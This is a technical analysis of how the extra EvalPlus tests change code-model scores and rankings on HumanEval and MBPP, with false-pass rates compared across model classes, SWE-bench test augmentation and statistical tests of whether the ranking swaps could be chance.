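Of the fourteen models that appear in both tables, four fall on both benchmarks, one rises on both, and none rises on one and falls on the other. Bad luck with a few tasks could explain a fall on one benchmark, but it is a less convincing explanation for a fall on both, because different people wrote each benchmark's tasks.

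| Model | Rank on HumanEval | Rank on MBPP | False-pass rate, HumanEval | False-pass rate, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteRabbitNeo-33B | 14= to 19 | 5 to 8 | about 13% | 18.6% |
| XwinCoder-34B | 8 to 11 | 6 to 9 | 10.5% | 18.1% |
| CodeLlama-70B-Instruct | 14= to 16 | 8= to 11= | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| WizardCoder-Python-34B | 12= to 17= | 12= to 13 | 11.7% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct | 11 to 8= | 12= to 7 | 5.0% | 13.4% |
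| Median of the 14 models | – | – | 7.9% | 16.2% |

A model's rank depends on the scores of the models near it, so some of these moves mean less than others. WizardCoder-Python-34B slips one place on MBPP only because DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct, which had tied with it, moves ahead. CodeLlama-70B-Instruct falls two places on HumanEval because Phind-CodeLlama and Magicoder-S-CL-7B overtake it and OpenChat, which had tied with it, moves ahead, though it also overtakes WizardCoder-Python-34B. If the HumanEval ranking left out the models that are missing from the MBPP table, CodeLlama-70B-Instruct would have risen one place.

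The false-pass rates are better evidence that the pattern is real. Four of the five models with the highest rates on HumanEval are also among the five highest on MBPP. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct has the lowest rate of the 14 models on MBPP, and only GPT-4-Turbo has a lower rate on HumanEval.

Three individual pairs swap on both benchmarks:

- DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct overtakes XwinCoder-34B.
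- DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct overtakes DeepSeek-Coder-7B-instruct-v1.5.
- speechless-coder-ds-6.7B overtakes WhiteRabbitNeo-33B.

The DeepSeek pair is the most likely to have mattered to someone choosing a model, because version 1.5 succeeded the 6.7B model and was almost the same size. On the original tests, version 1.5 passes two more tasks than the 6.7B model on HumanEval and eight more on MBPP. With the added tests, it passes one fewer on HumanEval and five fewer on MBPP.

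The agreement between the two benchmarks may partly reflect how well each model handles one kind of input, because EvalPlus produced the added tests for both in much the same way. The recurring moves are still consistent with a lasting difference between models, and they are better evidence of one than a single reversal on HumanEval would be. Phind-CodeLlama and GPT-4, two of the best-known cases, cannot be checked on both benchmarks. Magicoder-S-CL-7B rises five places on HumanEval with the added tests, but only one on MBPP, from 18th to joint 17th.

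### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Laboratories still publish both scores, mostly for small and open models. *OpenCodeInstruct* (Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA project that trained small Llama and Qwen models on five million programming exercises, with answers from a larger model in Alibaba's Qwen series. Its table covers 14 instruction-tuned models, and on each benchmark two of the 91 pairs of models change order when the extra tests are added.

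The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) scores eight versions of an open coding model. On each benchmark, one of the 28 pairs changes order when the extra tests are added. IBM's technical article *Granite 4.1 LLMs* (2026) contains one such swap among its three base models and none among the instruction-tuned ones. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) contains another, involving Seed-Coder-8B, which ByteDance introduced in *Seed-Coder* (2025).

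| Ahead on the original tests | Ahead with the added tests | Benchmark | Original scores | Augmented scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQuest 40B-Loop-Thinking | IQuest 40B-Instruct | HumanEval | 97.6 and 96.3 | 89.6 and 90.2 |
| NVIDIA's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | HumanEval | 84.8 and 84.1 | 79.7 and 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NVIDIA's Llama-3.2-3B | HumanEval | 69.5 and 68.9 | 62.8 and 65.2 |
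| Granite 4.1 30B base | Granite 4.1 8B base | HumanEval | 69.5 and 68.3 | 61.6 and 62.2 |
| IQuest 40B-Loop-Instruct | IQuest 40B-Instruct | MBPP | 92.9 and 91.8 | 77.2 and 77.8 |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | MBPP | 85.2 and 83.5 | 71.2 and 71.7 |
| NVIDIA's Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | OpenCoder-8B-Instruct | MBPP | 80.2 and 79.1 | 68.3 and 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MBPP | 69.2 and 68.3 | 59.4 and 60.6 |

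Swaps still occur, even at the top of the scale. But all eight of these pairs started less than two points apart, and most ended less than one point apart. The largest final gap is 2.4 points, between NVIDIA's 3B version of Llama and Meta's 8B model.

The Granite swap disappears in a second set of figures. *Granite-4.1-30B-Base*, IBM's model card for the larger base model, gives its original score as 67.7 instead of 69.5, a difference of three tasks. That puts it behind the 8B model on both suites, so their order doesn't change. The card also lists the 8B base model at 63.8 on MBPP, almost 18 points below the 3B one. A gap that large between sister models looks more like a fault in the set-up than a difference in ability, which suggests that a published score can be off by far more than the margins in most swaps.

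The original tests can barely separate the strongest models. The two best IQuest models pass 160 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scores from 94.5% to 96.3% on the original HumanEval, or 155 to 158 tasks, depending on which of five ways of prompting is used. Changing the prompt can therefore shift GPT-5's score by three tasks, which is more than the two-task lead that IQuest's 40B-Loop-Thinking loses on HumanEval+.

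The added tests seem more useful here for separating models than for changing their order. Five of the IQuest models score between 90.5 and 92.9 on MBPP, but between 72.0 and 77.8 on MBPP+. The 14B-Thinking model trails 40B-Instruct by 1.3 points on MBPP and by 5.8 on MBPP+.

Something similar happens with the instruction-tuned Granite models. The 30B model solves 147 tasks on HumanEval and the 8B model solves 143. On HumanEval+, they solve 141 and 132, so the gap more than doubles. The headline benchmark table on IBM's product page includes only the original HumanEval score, so customers would not see the wider gap there.

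#### Reversals that come from mixed sources

Some apparent ranking swaps in recent papers are not caused by the added tests. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), which presents the 2.5-billion-parameter Mify-Coder, combines scores published by others with scores from its own runs. It lists Meta's Llama-3.3-70B at 88.4 on HumanEval but 42.7 on HumanEval+. Taken literally, these scores would mean that more than half of Llama's programs that passed HumanEval were wrong, and that Llama fell from 35 points ahead of Mify-Coder to six points behind.

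No model of comparable strength on EvalPlus's own leaderboard loses nearly that much. In the same comparison, a second model, OLMo-3-7B, scores higher with the added tests than without them, which is impossible if the same programs are run on both suites. The paper attributes this to its mixture of published and newly run results. A swap in rank is evidence about the tests only if each model's two scores come from the same programs.

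Labels can mislead too. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps---or One* (2026) uses the 378 tasks from the newer, smaller version of *MBPP+* but runs only the original MBPP tests on them. The paper states this clearly and describes its results as being on the "MBPP+ task set". Anyone who copied them into an MBPP+ table would be comparing them with other models' scores on the augmented tests, which would give the copied model an advantage of perhaps ten points or more.

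#### Who still reports the benchmarks

In November 2026, LLM Reference's *MBPP+*, a page that collects published scores, listed 27 models with scores from 43.7 to 83.1. The named sources include Baidu, Tencent, IBM and the French cloud company OVHcloud. Several of the models are base models, for which completing short functions is still a convenient test. PrismML reports MBPP+ scores for 27B models it has compressed so that each weight has only two or three possible values, presumably to show how much ability they retain.

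Academic researchers also still use both benchmarks. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates a training method on HumanEval, MBPP, their augmented versions, and LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming-contest problems. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) uses tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to study how models respond to tests in the prompt. One of its five models is DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct, which had risen on both leaderboards more than two years earlier.

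Developers now compare the strongest models on harder or longer tasks. *Stable-DiffCoder* describes HumanEval and MBPP as saturated and adds a set of harder Python problems to separate strong models. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a newer model in the IQuest series, compares it with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmarks such as DeepSWE, where a model works as an agent on software projects. The IQuest model scores 64.6 on DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5 scores 73.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 73.0, all much further from the maximum than the top scores on HumanEval+.

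### The same exercise on SWE-bench

Weak tests also affect benchmarks made from real software. SWE-bench gives an agent a reported problem from a Python project on GitHub and runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and also corrected the software that reads the test results. This exposed 176 wrongly accepted fixes on the Lite version of the benchmark and 169 on the Verified version, whose tasks professional developers had screened. The extra tests alone catch 170 and 92 of these, so much of the change on Verified comes from the corrected software. On Lite, 18 of 44 agents change rank. On Verified, 11 of 45 do, and Amazon's agent goes from sole first place to a tie for first with devlo. Counted the same way, 13 of the top 20 models change rank on HumanEval. But an agent's rank can change just because a tie forms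 or breaks, or because a neighbour moves. In the paper's tables, only eight of 946 pairs of agents swap order on Lite and two of 990 on Verified. These are smaller shares than on EvalPlus's full lists, where 1.7% of pairs swap on HumanEval and 2.5% on MBPP.

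## Which kinds of model gained most from the weak tests

On HumanEval, base models have the highest false-pass rates. Proprietary models and the best open instruction-tuned models have lower, similar rates, and the small distilled models' rates are no higher than those of the large models. Much of the gap between base models and the others seems to exist because base models are weaker at programming. On MBPP, the gap is small.

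### False-pass rates by class

The table uses EvalPlus leaderboard data from early 2024. It covers all five proprietary models, the 16 open instruction-tuned models in the HumanEval top 20, and nine well-known base models. The percentages are false-pass rates on HumanEval, from lowest to highest.

| Class | Models | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | GPT-4-Turbo 4.3%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 7.9%, GPT-3.5 9.2%, GPT-4 10.3%, Gemini Pro 12.5% | 9.2% |
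| Open, instruction-tuned | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct 5.0%, code-millenials-34B 5.7%, Phind-CodeLlama-34B 6.0%, Magicoder-S-CL-7B 6.0%, OpenChat-3.5-7B 6.8%, DeepSeek-Coder-7B-instruct-v1.5 7.3%, DeepSeek-Coder-33B-instruct 7.5%, speechless-codellama-34B 7.9%, Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B 7.9%, WizardCoder-33B 8.4%, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-instruct 8.4%, CodeLlama-70B-Instruct 9.3%, speechless-coder-ds-6.7B 9.4%, XwinCoder-34B 10.5%, WizardCoder-Python-34B 11.7%, WhiteRabbitNeo-33B about 13% | 7.9% |
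| Base | Code Llama 7B 6.5%, Code Llama 70B 9.9%, Code Llama 13B 10.0%, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B 10.6%, DeepSeek-Coder-33B 13.1%, StarCoder 15B 14.3%, Code Llama 34B 15.3%, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B 16.7%, Mistral 7B 17.0% | 13.1% |

The spread within each class is wider than the gap between any two medians. Gemini Pro's rate is almost three times GPT-4-Turbo's, and WhiteRabbitNeo's is more than twice that of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct. Whether a model is proprietary or open is therefore a poor guide to how much the original tests inflated its score.

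The choice of base models makes little difference to their median, which is 12.5% for all 18 on the list that pass at least 40 tasks. The choice matters more for the open instruction-tuned models, because the 16 in the table are the best of a larger group. Another 12 that EvalPlus tested with a chat-style prompt rank below the top 20. Their median is 11%, which is closer to the base models' median than to that of the 16 in the table.

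Which class gained most also depends on how the gain is measured. Base models gained most as a share of their passes but least in number of tasks, because they pass so few to begin with. The median base model has 8 false passes, the median open instruction-tuned model 10 and the median proprietary model 11, so someone reading a single score would have overrated the proprietary models by the most percentage points. The share of passes is still the better guide to changes in rank.

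The classes are hard to tell apart on MBPP. The median rate is 15.5% for the three proprietary models with scores, 16.9% for 15 of the 16 open instruction-tuned models, and 18.4% for eight of the nine base models. Gemini Pro has a higher rate (20.6%) than most of the base models. Code Llama 7B has the lowest rate of the base models on HumanEval but one of the highest on MBPP (20.3%). Its HumanEval rate is based on only four false passes, so the low rate was probably luck.

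### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its own instruction-tuned version removes many of the differences between developers. The leaderboard has four such pairs, but one is imperfect because the model listed as "CodeLlama-70B" is a version that Meta specialised in Python, while CodeLlama-70B-Instruct came from the general model. The leaderboard also lacks an MBPP score for the DeepSeek-Coder-33B base model, so that score comes from Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), whose MBPP scores for the two smaller DeepSeek base models match the leaderboard exactly.

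| Model | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, tuned | MBPP, base | MBPP, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 5 of 47 (10.6%) | 9 of 107 (8.4%) | 35 of 222 (15.8%) | 43 of 255 (16.9%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 13 of 78 (16.7%) | 6 of 121 (5.0%) | 54 of 280 (19.3%) | 39 of 292 (13.4%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 11 of 84 (13.1%) | 10 of 133 (7.5%) | 54 of 296 (18.2%) | 48 of 314 (15.3%) |
| Code Llama 70B | 9 of 91 (9.9%) | 11 of 118 (9.3%) | 48 of 261 (18.4%) | 55 of 301 (18.3%) |

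Each cell gives the number of false passes out of all passes on the original tests. On HumanEval, the tuned version has the lower rate of false passes in every pair, but for different reasons. The 6.7B model has fewer than half as many false passes after tuning. The 33B model has almost the same number, but it passes 49 more tasks. The 1.3B model has more false passes after tuning, and its rate falls only because it passes more than twice as many tasks.

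The effect is smaller on MBPP. The rate falls clearly for the 6.7B model and modestly for the 33B model. It barely changes for Code Llama and rises slightly for the 1.3B model.

The 1.3B base model's false-pass rate on HumanEval is also unreliable. The *Qwen2.5-Coder* report lists the model at 34.8% on the original tests and 26.8% with the added ones, so 13 of its 57 passes were false, or 23%. That is more than double the rate from the leaderboard for the same model. With so few passes, a change in the set-up can easily cause a difference this large.

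The same report has six pairs of Alibaba's own models, and on HumanEval they all move in the same direction:

| Qwen2.5-Coder | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7 of 46 (15.2%) | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| 1.5B | 12 of 72 (16.7%) | 7 of 116 (6.0%) |
| 3B | 16 of 86 (18.6%) | 6 of 138 (4.3%) |
| 7B | 14 of 101 (13.9%) | 7 of 145 (4.8%) |
| 14B | 10 of 105 (9.5%) | 4 of 147 (2.7%) |
| 32B | 9 of 108 (8.3%) | 9 of 152 (5.9%) |

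On MBPP the rate falls in only four of the six pairs. It rises slightly for the 3B model and from 11% to about 17% for the smallest model, the 0.5B. These comparisons are rougher because the report seems to mix two versions of the benchmark. Some of its percentages for the tuned models are possible only with 399 tasks and others only with 378.

#### Where tuning did not help

Meta's own instruction-tuned Code Llama models are the main exception. The *Qwen2.5-Coder* report gives scores for four of them, and the three smaller ones have higher false-pass rates on HumanEval than the base models on the leaderboard:

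- 7B: 17.9%, against 6.5% for the base model;
- 13B: 19.7%, against 10.0%;
- 34B: 16.5%, against 15.3%.

ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* report, which scores many other developers' models, adds two more cases. OpenCoder-8B's loss goes from 4.6% to 5.8%, and Code Llama 70B's goes from 3.5% to 8.5% if the comparison uses the general base model rather than the Python one. The 3.5% may be an artifact of the set-up, since the same model also loses only 8% of its passes on MBPP, where the next smallest loss among the base models in that table is about 12%.

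Adding the remaining pairs in the two reports brings the total to 19, and the HumanEval rate falls in 14 of them. The 14 differ from the other five mostly in how much tuning improved the original score. The rate falls in all 13 pairs where the tuned model passes at least 35 more tasks than its base model. Among the six pairs with a smaller gain, it falls only for Seed-Coder and rises for the rest. Meta's tuned 13B and 34B models pass fewer tasks than their base models.

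Three 34B versions of Code Llama from other developers had much lower rates than Meta's 16.5%: Phind-CodeLlama at 6.0%, speechless-codellama at 7.9% and WizardCoder-Python at 11.7%. Whether instruction tuning lowers the rate seems to depend on the training data and on how much the model learns from it.

#### The prompt as a confounder

EvalPlus tests most tuned models in a chat setting and most base models by having them continue the code directly, so any comparison between the two groups is also a comparison between prompts.

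*Seed-Coder* notes that Alibaba's base models come with a chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Using it raised the base models' scores considerably. For the 7B model, passes on the original HumanEval tests rose from 101 to 118 and false passes fell from 14 to 8, so the share of passes that were false halved, from 14% to 7%, with no further training. The tuned version's share is 4.8%, so most of the apparent effect of tuning on this model could come from the template.

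The result is the opposite for the 14B base model. It passes 32 more tasks with the template, but its rate stays at 9.5%, and only the tuned version's rate falls to 2.7%. A base model that answers well in a chat format has presumably seen similar text during pretraining, so neither case cleanly separates the effect of the prompt from that of the tuning.

### Small and distilled models

The rates don't support the idea that small models that learned from stronger ones gained most from the weak tests. One might expect this because a student could copy the style of its teacher's answers without the same care and still pass three or seven simple tests.

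The teacher's contribution varies a good deal from model to model. According to Microsoft's model card, phi-2's training data was 250 billion tokens of synthetic text written by GPT-3.5 and web pages that GPT-4 had assessed. Microsoft's announcement says the synthetic text was meant to teach common sense and general knowledge, including science and daily life. Microsoft also carried over what an earlier 1.3B model had learned. So phi-2 is distilled, but not mainly from a stronger model's solutions to programming exercises.

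The WizardCoder models are closer to the usual idea of distillation, since ChatGPT both rewrote and answered their exercises. Luo and colleagues applied this to both StarCoder and Code Llama. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method for Magicoder, in which a model reads snippets of open-source code and writes an exercise inspired by each one, which was partly an attempt to depend less on a powerful teacher. OpenChat-3.5-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-instruct are small, but it is less clear that they count as distilled, so they are evidence only about size.

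| Model | False-pass rate, HumanEval | False-pass rate, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| phi-2 (2.7B) | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| Magicoder-S-CL-7B | 6.0% | 17.2% |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 7.9% | 14.6% |
| WizardCoder-Python-7B | 15.2% | 16.8% |
| WizardCoder-15B | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| WizardCoder-Python-34B | 11.7% | 18.2% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 6.8% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-instruct | 8.4% | 16.9% |

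Phi-2 is best compared with base models that pass about as many HumanEval tasks. It passes 80, of which 6 are false passes. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Code Llama 34B pass between 78 and 85, of which 11 to 13 are false passes. Phi-2 also has a lower rate of false passes than these three on MBPP, though the difference is smaller. Phi-2 is only one model, but it rose in the rankings when readers might have expected it, more than any other model, to fall.

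Distillation doesn't guarantee a low rate either. Within the WizardCoder series, the HumanEval rate ranges from 8% to 15%. WizardCoder-15B has a lower rate than StarCoder on HumanEval (9.6% against 14.3%) but a slightly higher one on MBPP (17.3% against 16.4%). On HumanEval, WizardCoder-Python-34B does worse than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and phi-2 does slightly better.

Model size doesn't predict the rate any better. Of the 16 open instruction-tuned models in the top 20, seven have 7 billion parameters or fewer and nine have 33 billion or more. Together, 7.2% of the smaller models' passes are false, compared with 8.9% for the larger models. The tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models range from 0.5B to 32B, and the largest has a higher rate than the 3B, 7B and 14B versions. Small models further down the leaderboard have high rates, often around 15%, but they are much weaker than the small models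 at the top.

A low rate is good evidence that weak tests did not inflate a model's score, but it does not rule out memorisation. A model that had memorised correct solutions would pass both test suites and have a low rate too. *Qwen2.5-Coder* and *Seed-Coder* both describe removing training text that shared ten consecutive words with the benchmarks, which would catch copies but not paraphrases.

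### Proprietary and open models from 2024

The *Qwen2.5-Coder* report also scores six proprietary models released by late 2024. Comparing these with open models is fairer than comparing the two groups on the early leaderboard, because by late 2024 the best open models scored about as well on HumanEval as the proprietary ones.

| Model | Original score | Augmented score | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
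| GPT-4o-mini | 87.8 | 84.8 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 86.0 | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 92.1 | 86.0 | 6.6% |
| o1-preview | 95.1 | 88.4 | 7.1% |
| o1-mini | 97.6 | 90.2 | 7.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 89.0 | 81.1 | 8.9% |

Five open instruction-tuned models in the same table (four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and the much larger DeepSeek-Coder-V2) have original scores above 84. Their rates range from 2.7% to 5.9%, with a median of 4.3%, compared with 6.8% for the proprietary models. This suggests that the original HumanEval tests inflated the scores of the proprietary models slightly more than those of the best open ones.

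The difference is only a few tasks per model, and the open models come from just two developers. On MBPP it almost vanishes, with the proprietary models between 16% and 18% and the open ones between 14% and 17%. Still, the difference does not fit well with the idea that open models owed their high scores to weak tests.

### Why the rates differ

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A model can produce a false pass only by writing a wrong program, and a stronger model writes fewer of them. Let a be the augmented score, and let m be the share of programs failing the augmented tests that the original tests had accepted. The original score is then a + m(1 − a), and the false-pass rate is

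$$f = \frac{m(1-a)}{a + m(1-a)}$$

Suppose the original tests miss 15% of wrong programs, regardless of which model wrote the programs. A model with an augmented score of 40% will then have a false-pass rate (the share of programs passing the original tests that are wrong) of 18%, and a model with an augmented score of 70% will have a rate of 6%. The stronger model can therefore have a lower rate even if the tests miss the same share of its mistakes.

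DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fits this pattern almost exactly. The original tests accepted 13 of the 99 base-model programs that fail the augmented tests (13%) and 6 of the 49 from the tuned model (12%). The false-pass rate fell from 17% to 5% after tuning because the model got more tasks right. The original tests were about as likely as before to accept its wrong programs.

Among models with similar scores, the class of model makes very little difference to the share of passes that are false. Fifteen models on the early leaderboard pass between 78 and 105 HumanEval tasks. False passes make up 12.4% of all passes for the five base models in this group (counting phi-2), 11.2% for the nine open instruction-tuned models, and 12.5% for Gemini Pro.

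#### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

But m, the share of wrong programs that the original tests accepted, varies between models. It was 8% for the base models, 19% for the open instruction-tuned models and 23% for the proprietary models. The base models have the lowest share even though they have the highest false-pass rates. The original tests accepted 15 of GPT-4's 34 wrong programs and 12 of o1-mini's 16.

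A likely reason is that a weak model often misunderstands the task, which almost any test will reveal, while a strong model usually has the right idea but fails on an unusual input. (Some of the last few failures may also be due to faults in the added tests.) Stronger models therefore make fewer mistakes, which lowers the false-pass rate, but each mistake is more likely to get past a handful of tests, which raises it. The first effect is usually larger. With GPT-4, the second was large enough to leave it with a false-pass rate of 10% and let GPT-4-Turbo overtake it.

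Weak tests still inflate the scores of strong models. *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, reports that as the number of tests per problem grows, scores fall for every model, including reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) ran GPT-5.3-codex, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three Claude models on 24 HumanEval tasks with the EvalPlus tests. Between 3% and 12% of first attempts had a bug. Most were ordinary logic errors that any test that exercises the code would catch, such as a loop in task 107 that stops one number too early. These rates cover all bugs, so they can't be compared with false-pass rates, and 24 tasks yield few bugs to classify. But if most bugs on the full benchmark are also this easy to catch, current models would have few false passes left on it.

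#### Different tasks

Stronger models also pass different tasks from weaker ones, and some tasks make false passes easier. Liu and colleagues found that inputs that expose mistakes are harder to find for some tasks than for others. Tasks such as adding two numbers or measuring a string's length are easy to solve and to test. The hardest tasks for the models require code that handles several conditions at once, accounts for inputs such as negative numbers when checking for primes, or runs efficiently.

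Weak models mostly have higher false-pass rates than strong ones, even though more of their passes come from simple tasks, where there is little room for a hidden mistake. The mix of tasks can't explain this, because it should give weak models lower rates. It may explain part of why the original tests miss so many of the strong models' errors, since those errors are mostly on hard-to-test tasks.

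Base and tuned versions of the same model can each solve problems that the other fails. Chang and colleagues found that, for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, base models still do better at filling a gap in existing code, where they solve more problems that the tuned version fails. A fair test would therefore compare false passes only on the tasks that both versions pass, which can't be done from published totals.

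#### Whether tuning teaches edge cases

Instruction tuning might also teach a model to handle empty lists, ties and negative numbers. Some recent training methods would encourage this directly. Alibaba had a model generate tests, ran candidate programs on them, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder to prefer the better program. *Seed-Coder* describes a similar method that also had the model revise failed solutions until they passed. Both families have lower HumanEval rates after tuning. But neither report measures the effect of this step alone, and StarCoder2-15B and the first DeepSeek-Coder models show similar drops.

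Tuned models tend to write more code around the core of a solution. Chang and colleagues noticed that these models add extra conditional branches, which is where a programmer would handle special cases. In their example, however, the extra branches make the program fail.

*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* gives more direct evidence of how models handle details that a description leaves open. It uses 20 kinds of task that each have two valid readings. For example, removing duplicates from a list could mean keeping the original order or sorting the result. Given only the description, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct wrote a program that followed neither reading consistently in 24% of cases, compared with 19% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and 5% or less for three newer Qwen models. One of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's faulty programs turned the list into a set and back, the same mistake that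 ChatGPT made in HumanEval's task 58.

So newer models seem more careful with such details. But all five models in the study answered in a chat format and none was a base model, so the result concerns progress between generations, not tuning. The study is also evidence against the idea that DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-instruct had a low false-pass rate because it handles edge cases well. That model followed the rule in only 69% of cases for one set of readings and 43% for the other, the worst result of the five, even when the description stated the rule explicitly.

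Tuning doesn't reliably make a model's confidence a better guide to which of its programs are correct. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, compared base and tuned versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+, measuring confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens it wrote. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92 after tuning, and its confidence in passing programs rose by a similar amount.

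Rathnasuriya and Yang then estimated how often a passing program gets higher confidence than a failing one, where 50% is no better than guessing. OpenCoder stayed at about that level, going from 52% to 51%, while DeepSeek-Coder improved from 44% to 57%. OpenCoder is also one of the few families whose false-pass rate did not fall with tuning, while DeepSeek-Coder's did. With only two families, this may be a coincidence. They also did not separate false passes from programs that the original tests would have caught.

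## How much of the reordering is chance

Most of the swaps depend on a handful of tasks. Under greedy decoding, a model writes nearly the same programs each time, so running the benchmark again would hardly change its score. But HumanEval's 164 exercises are a small selection from the many similar ones that could have been written, and a different selection might have put two close models in the opposite order. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) explains that a model may score higher because it is better or because the choice of questions happened to favor it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) notes an exception when people care about those exact questions, as in a driving test whose questions are public. That exception doesn't apply here, because hardly anyone needs HumanEval's 164 functions for their own sake.

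### The sign test

Every model attempts the same tasks, so researchers can compare two models task by task. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help decide which is better. Model A's lead over model B is $W_A - W_B$, where $W_A$ is the number of tasks that only A solves and $W_B$ is the number that only B solves.

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The sign test gives the probability, p, that a fair coin would split the disagreements at least as unevenly as the models did. With A ahead,

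$$p = \Pr[X \le W_B \ \text{or}\ X \ge W_A], \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(W_A + W_B,\ 0.5)$$

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

The statistical significance of a lead depends on how many tasks the two models disagree on, as well as on the size of the lead. *Eval Arena* (Wang et al., 2024) gives the example of two models that are ten tasks apart. If model A wins ten tasks and loses none, p is about 0.002, but if it wins 55 and loses 45, p is about 0.37.

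The published HumanEval+ totals show how many more problems one model solved than another, but not how many each solved that the other missed. The table assumes that each pair of models disagreed on 20 problems, to give a rough idea of how easily chance could explain the best-known reversals.

| Comparison on HumanEval+ | Lead | Assumed split | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama over ChatGPT | 2 tasks | 11 to 9 | 0.82 |
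| Phind-CodeLlama over ChatGPT | 6 tasks | 13 to 7 | 0.26 |
| Smallest significant lead with 20 disagreements | 10 tasks | 15 to 5 | 0.04 |

Two equally good models would produce a lead at least as large as WizardCoder's most of the time, and one at least as large as Phind's about a quarter of the time. SantaCoder and Vicuna 7B each lead by one task, which gives p = 1 however many disagreements there are, because an odd number of disagreements can't be split more evenly.

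Assuming 20 disagreements favours the reversals, because crux-eval found that two models with similar scores always disagree on at least about 20 tasks, and many pairs disagree on more. With 36 disagreements, p rises to about 0.87 for WizardCoder's lead and 0.40 for Phind's. Phind's lead would be significant only if Phind solved six tasks that ChatGPT failed and ChatGPT solved none that Phind failed, which is very unlikely given how often models disagree.

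Some researchers instead use *McNemar's test*, which is closely related. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies it to HumanEval+ to compare 27 ways of wording the prompt. The test divides the square of the lead by the number of disagreements, and the result must exceed 3.84 to be significant. An 11 to 9 split gives 0.2 and a 13 to 7 split gives 1.8, so neither is significant.

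### Thresholds from thousands of model pairs

Eval Arena used task-by-task results for many models to run the sign test on real splits, comparing thousands of pairs of models on 17 benchmarks. The table shows the HumanEval and MBPP results from crux-eval's *Eval-Arena* summary page, along with the same differences converted into numbers of tasks.

| | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
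| Number of tasks | 164 | 164 | 378 | 378 |
| Smallest difference with p below 0.05 | 4.9 points (8 tasks) | 6.7 points (11 tasks) | 3.7 points (14 tasks) | 4.2 points (16 tasks) |
| Largest difference with p above 0.05 | 9.8 points (16 tasks) | 9.8 points (16 tasks) | 5.8 points (22 tasks) | 5.6 points (21 tasks) |
| Signal-to-noise ratio for doubling model size | 1.12 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 1.66 |

On HumanEval+, no score gap below 6.7 points between two models was statistically significant, and every gap above 9.8 points was. For gaps in between, significance depends on how often only one of the two models solves a problem.

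The smaller figure is a generous threshold because it comes from the most favourable pair of models. On the original HumanEval, for instance, a lead of eight tasks is significant only if the two models disagree on 12 tasks or fewer. Such a pair is probably two weak models, which solve too few tasks to disagree on many. Loosening the standard to p = 0.20 doesn't help much, since the difference needed is still about five points on HumanEval and HumanEval+, according to crux-eval.

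### Why more tests don't reduce the noise

EvalPlus raised the number of tests per HumanEval task from about ten to 764 but kept the number of tasks at 164. Each task still contributes a single pass or fail to the score. The added tests make that result more accurate, but they don't reduce the effect of luck on the score, which depends on the number of tasks.

The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a model that passes a share p of N tasks, it is

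$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.9 points for 164 tasks and 2.6 points for 378. Halving it takes four times as many tasks, and the number of tests per task does not enter the formula.

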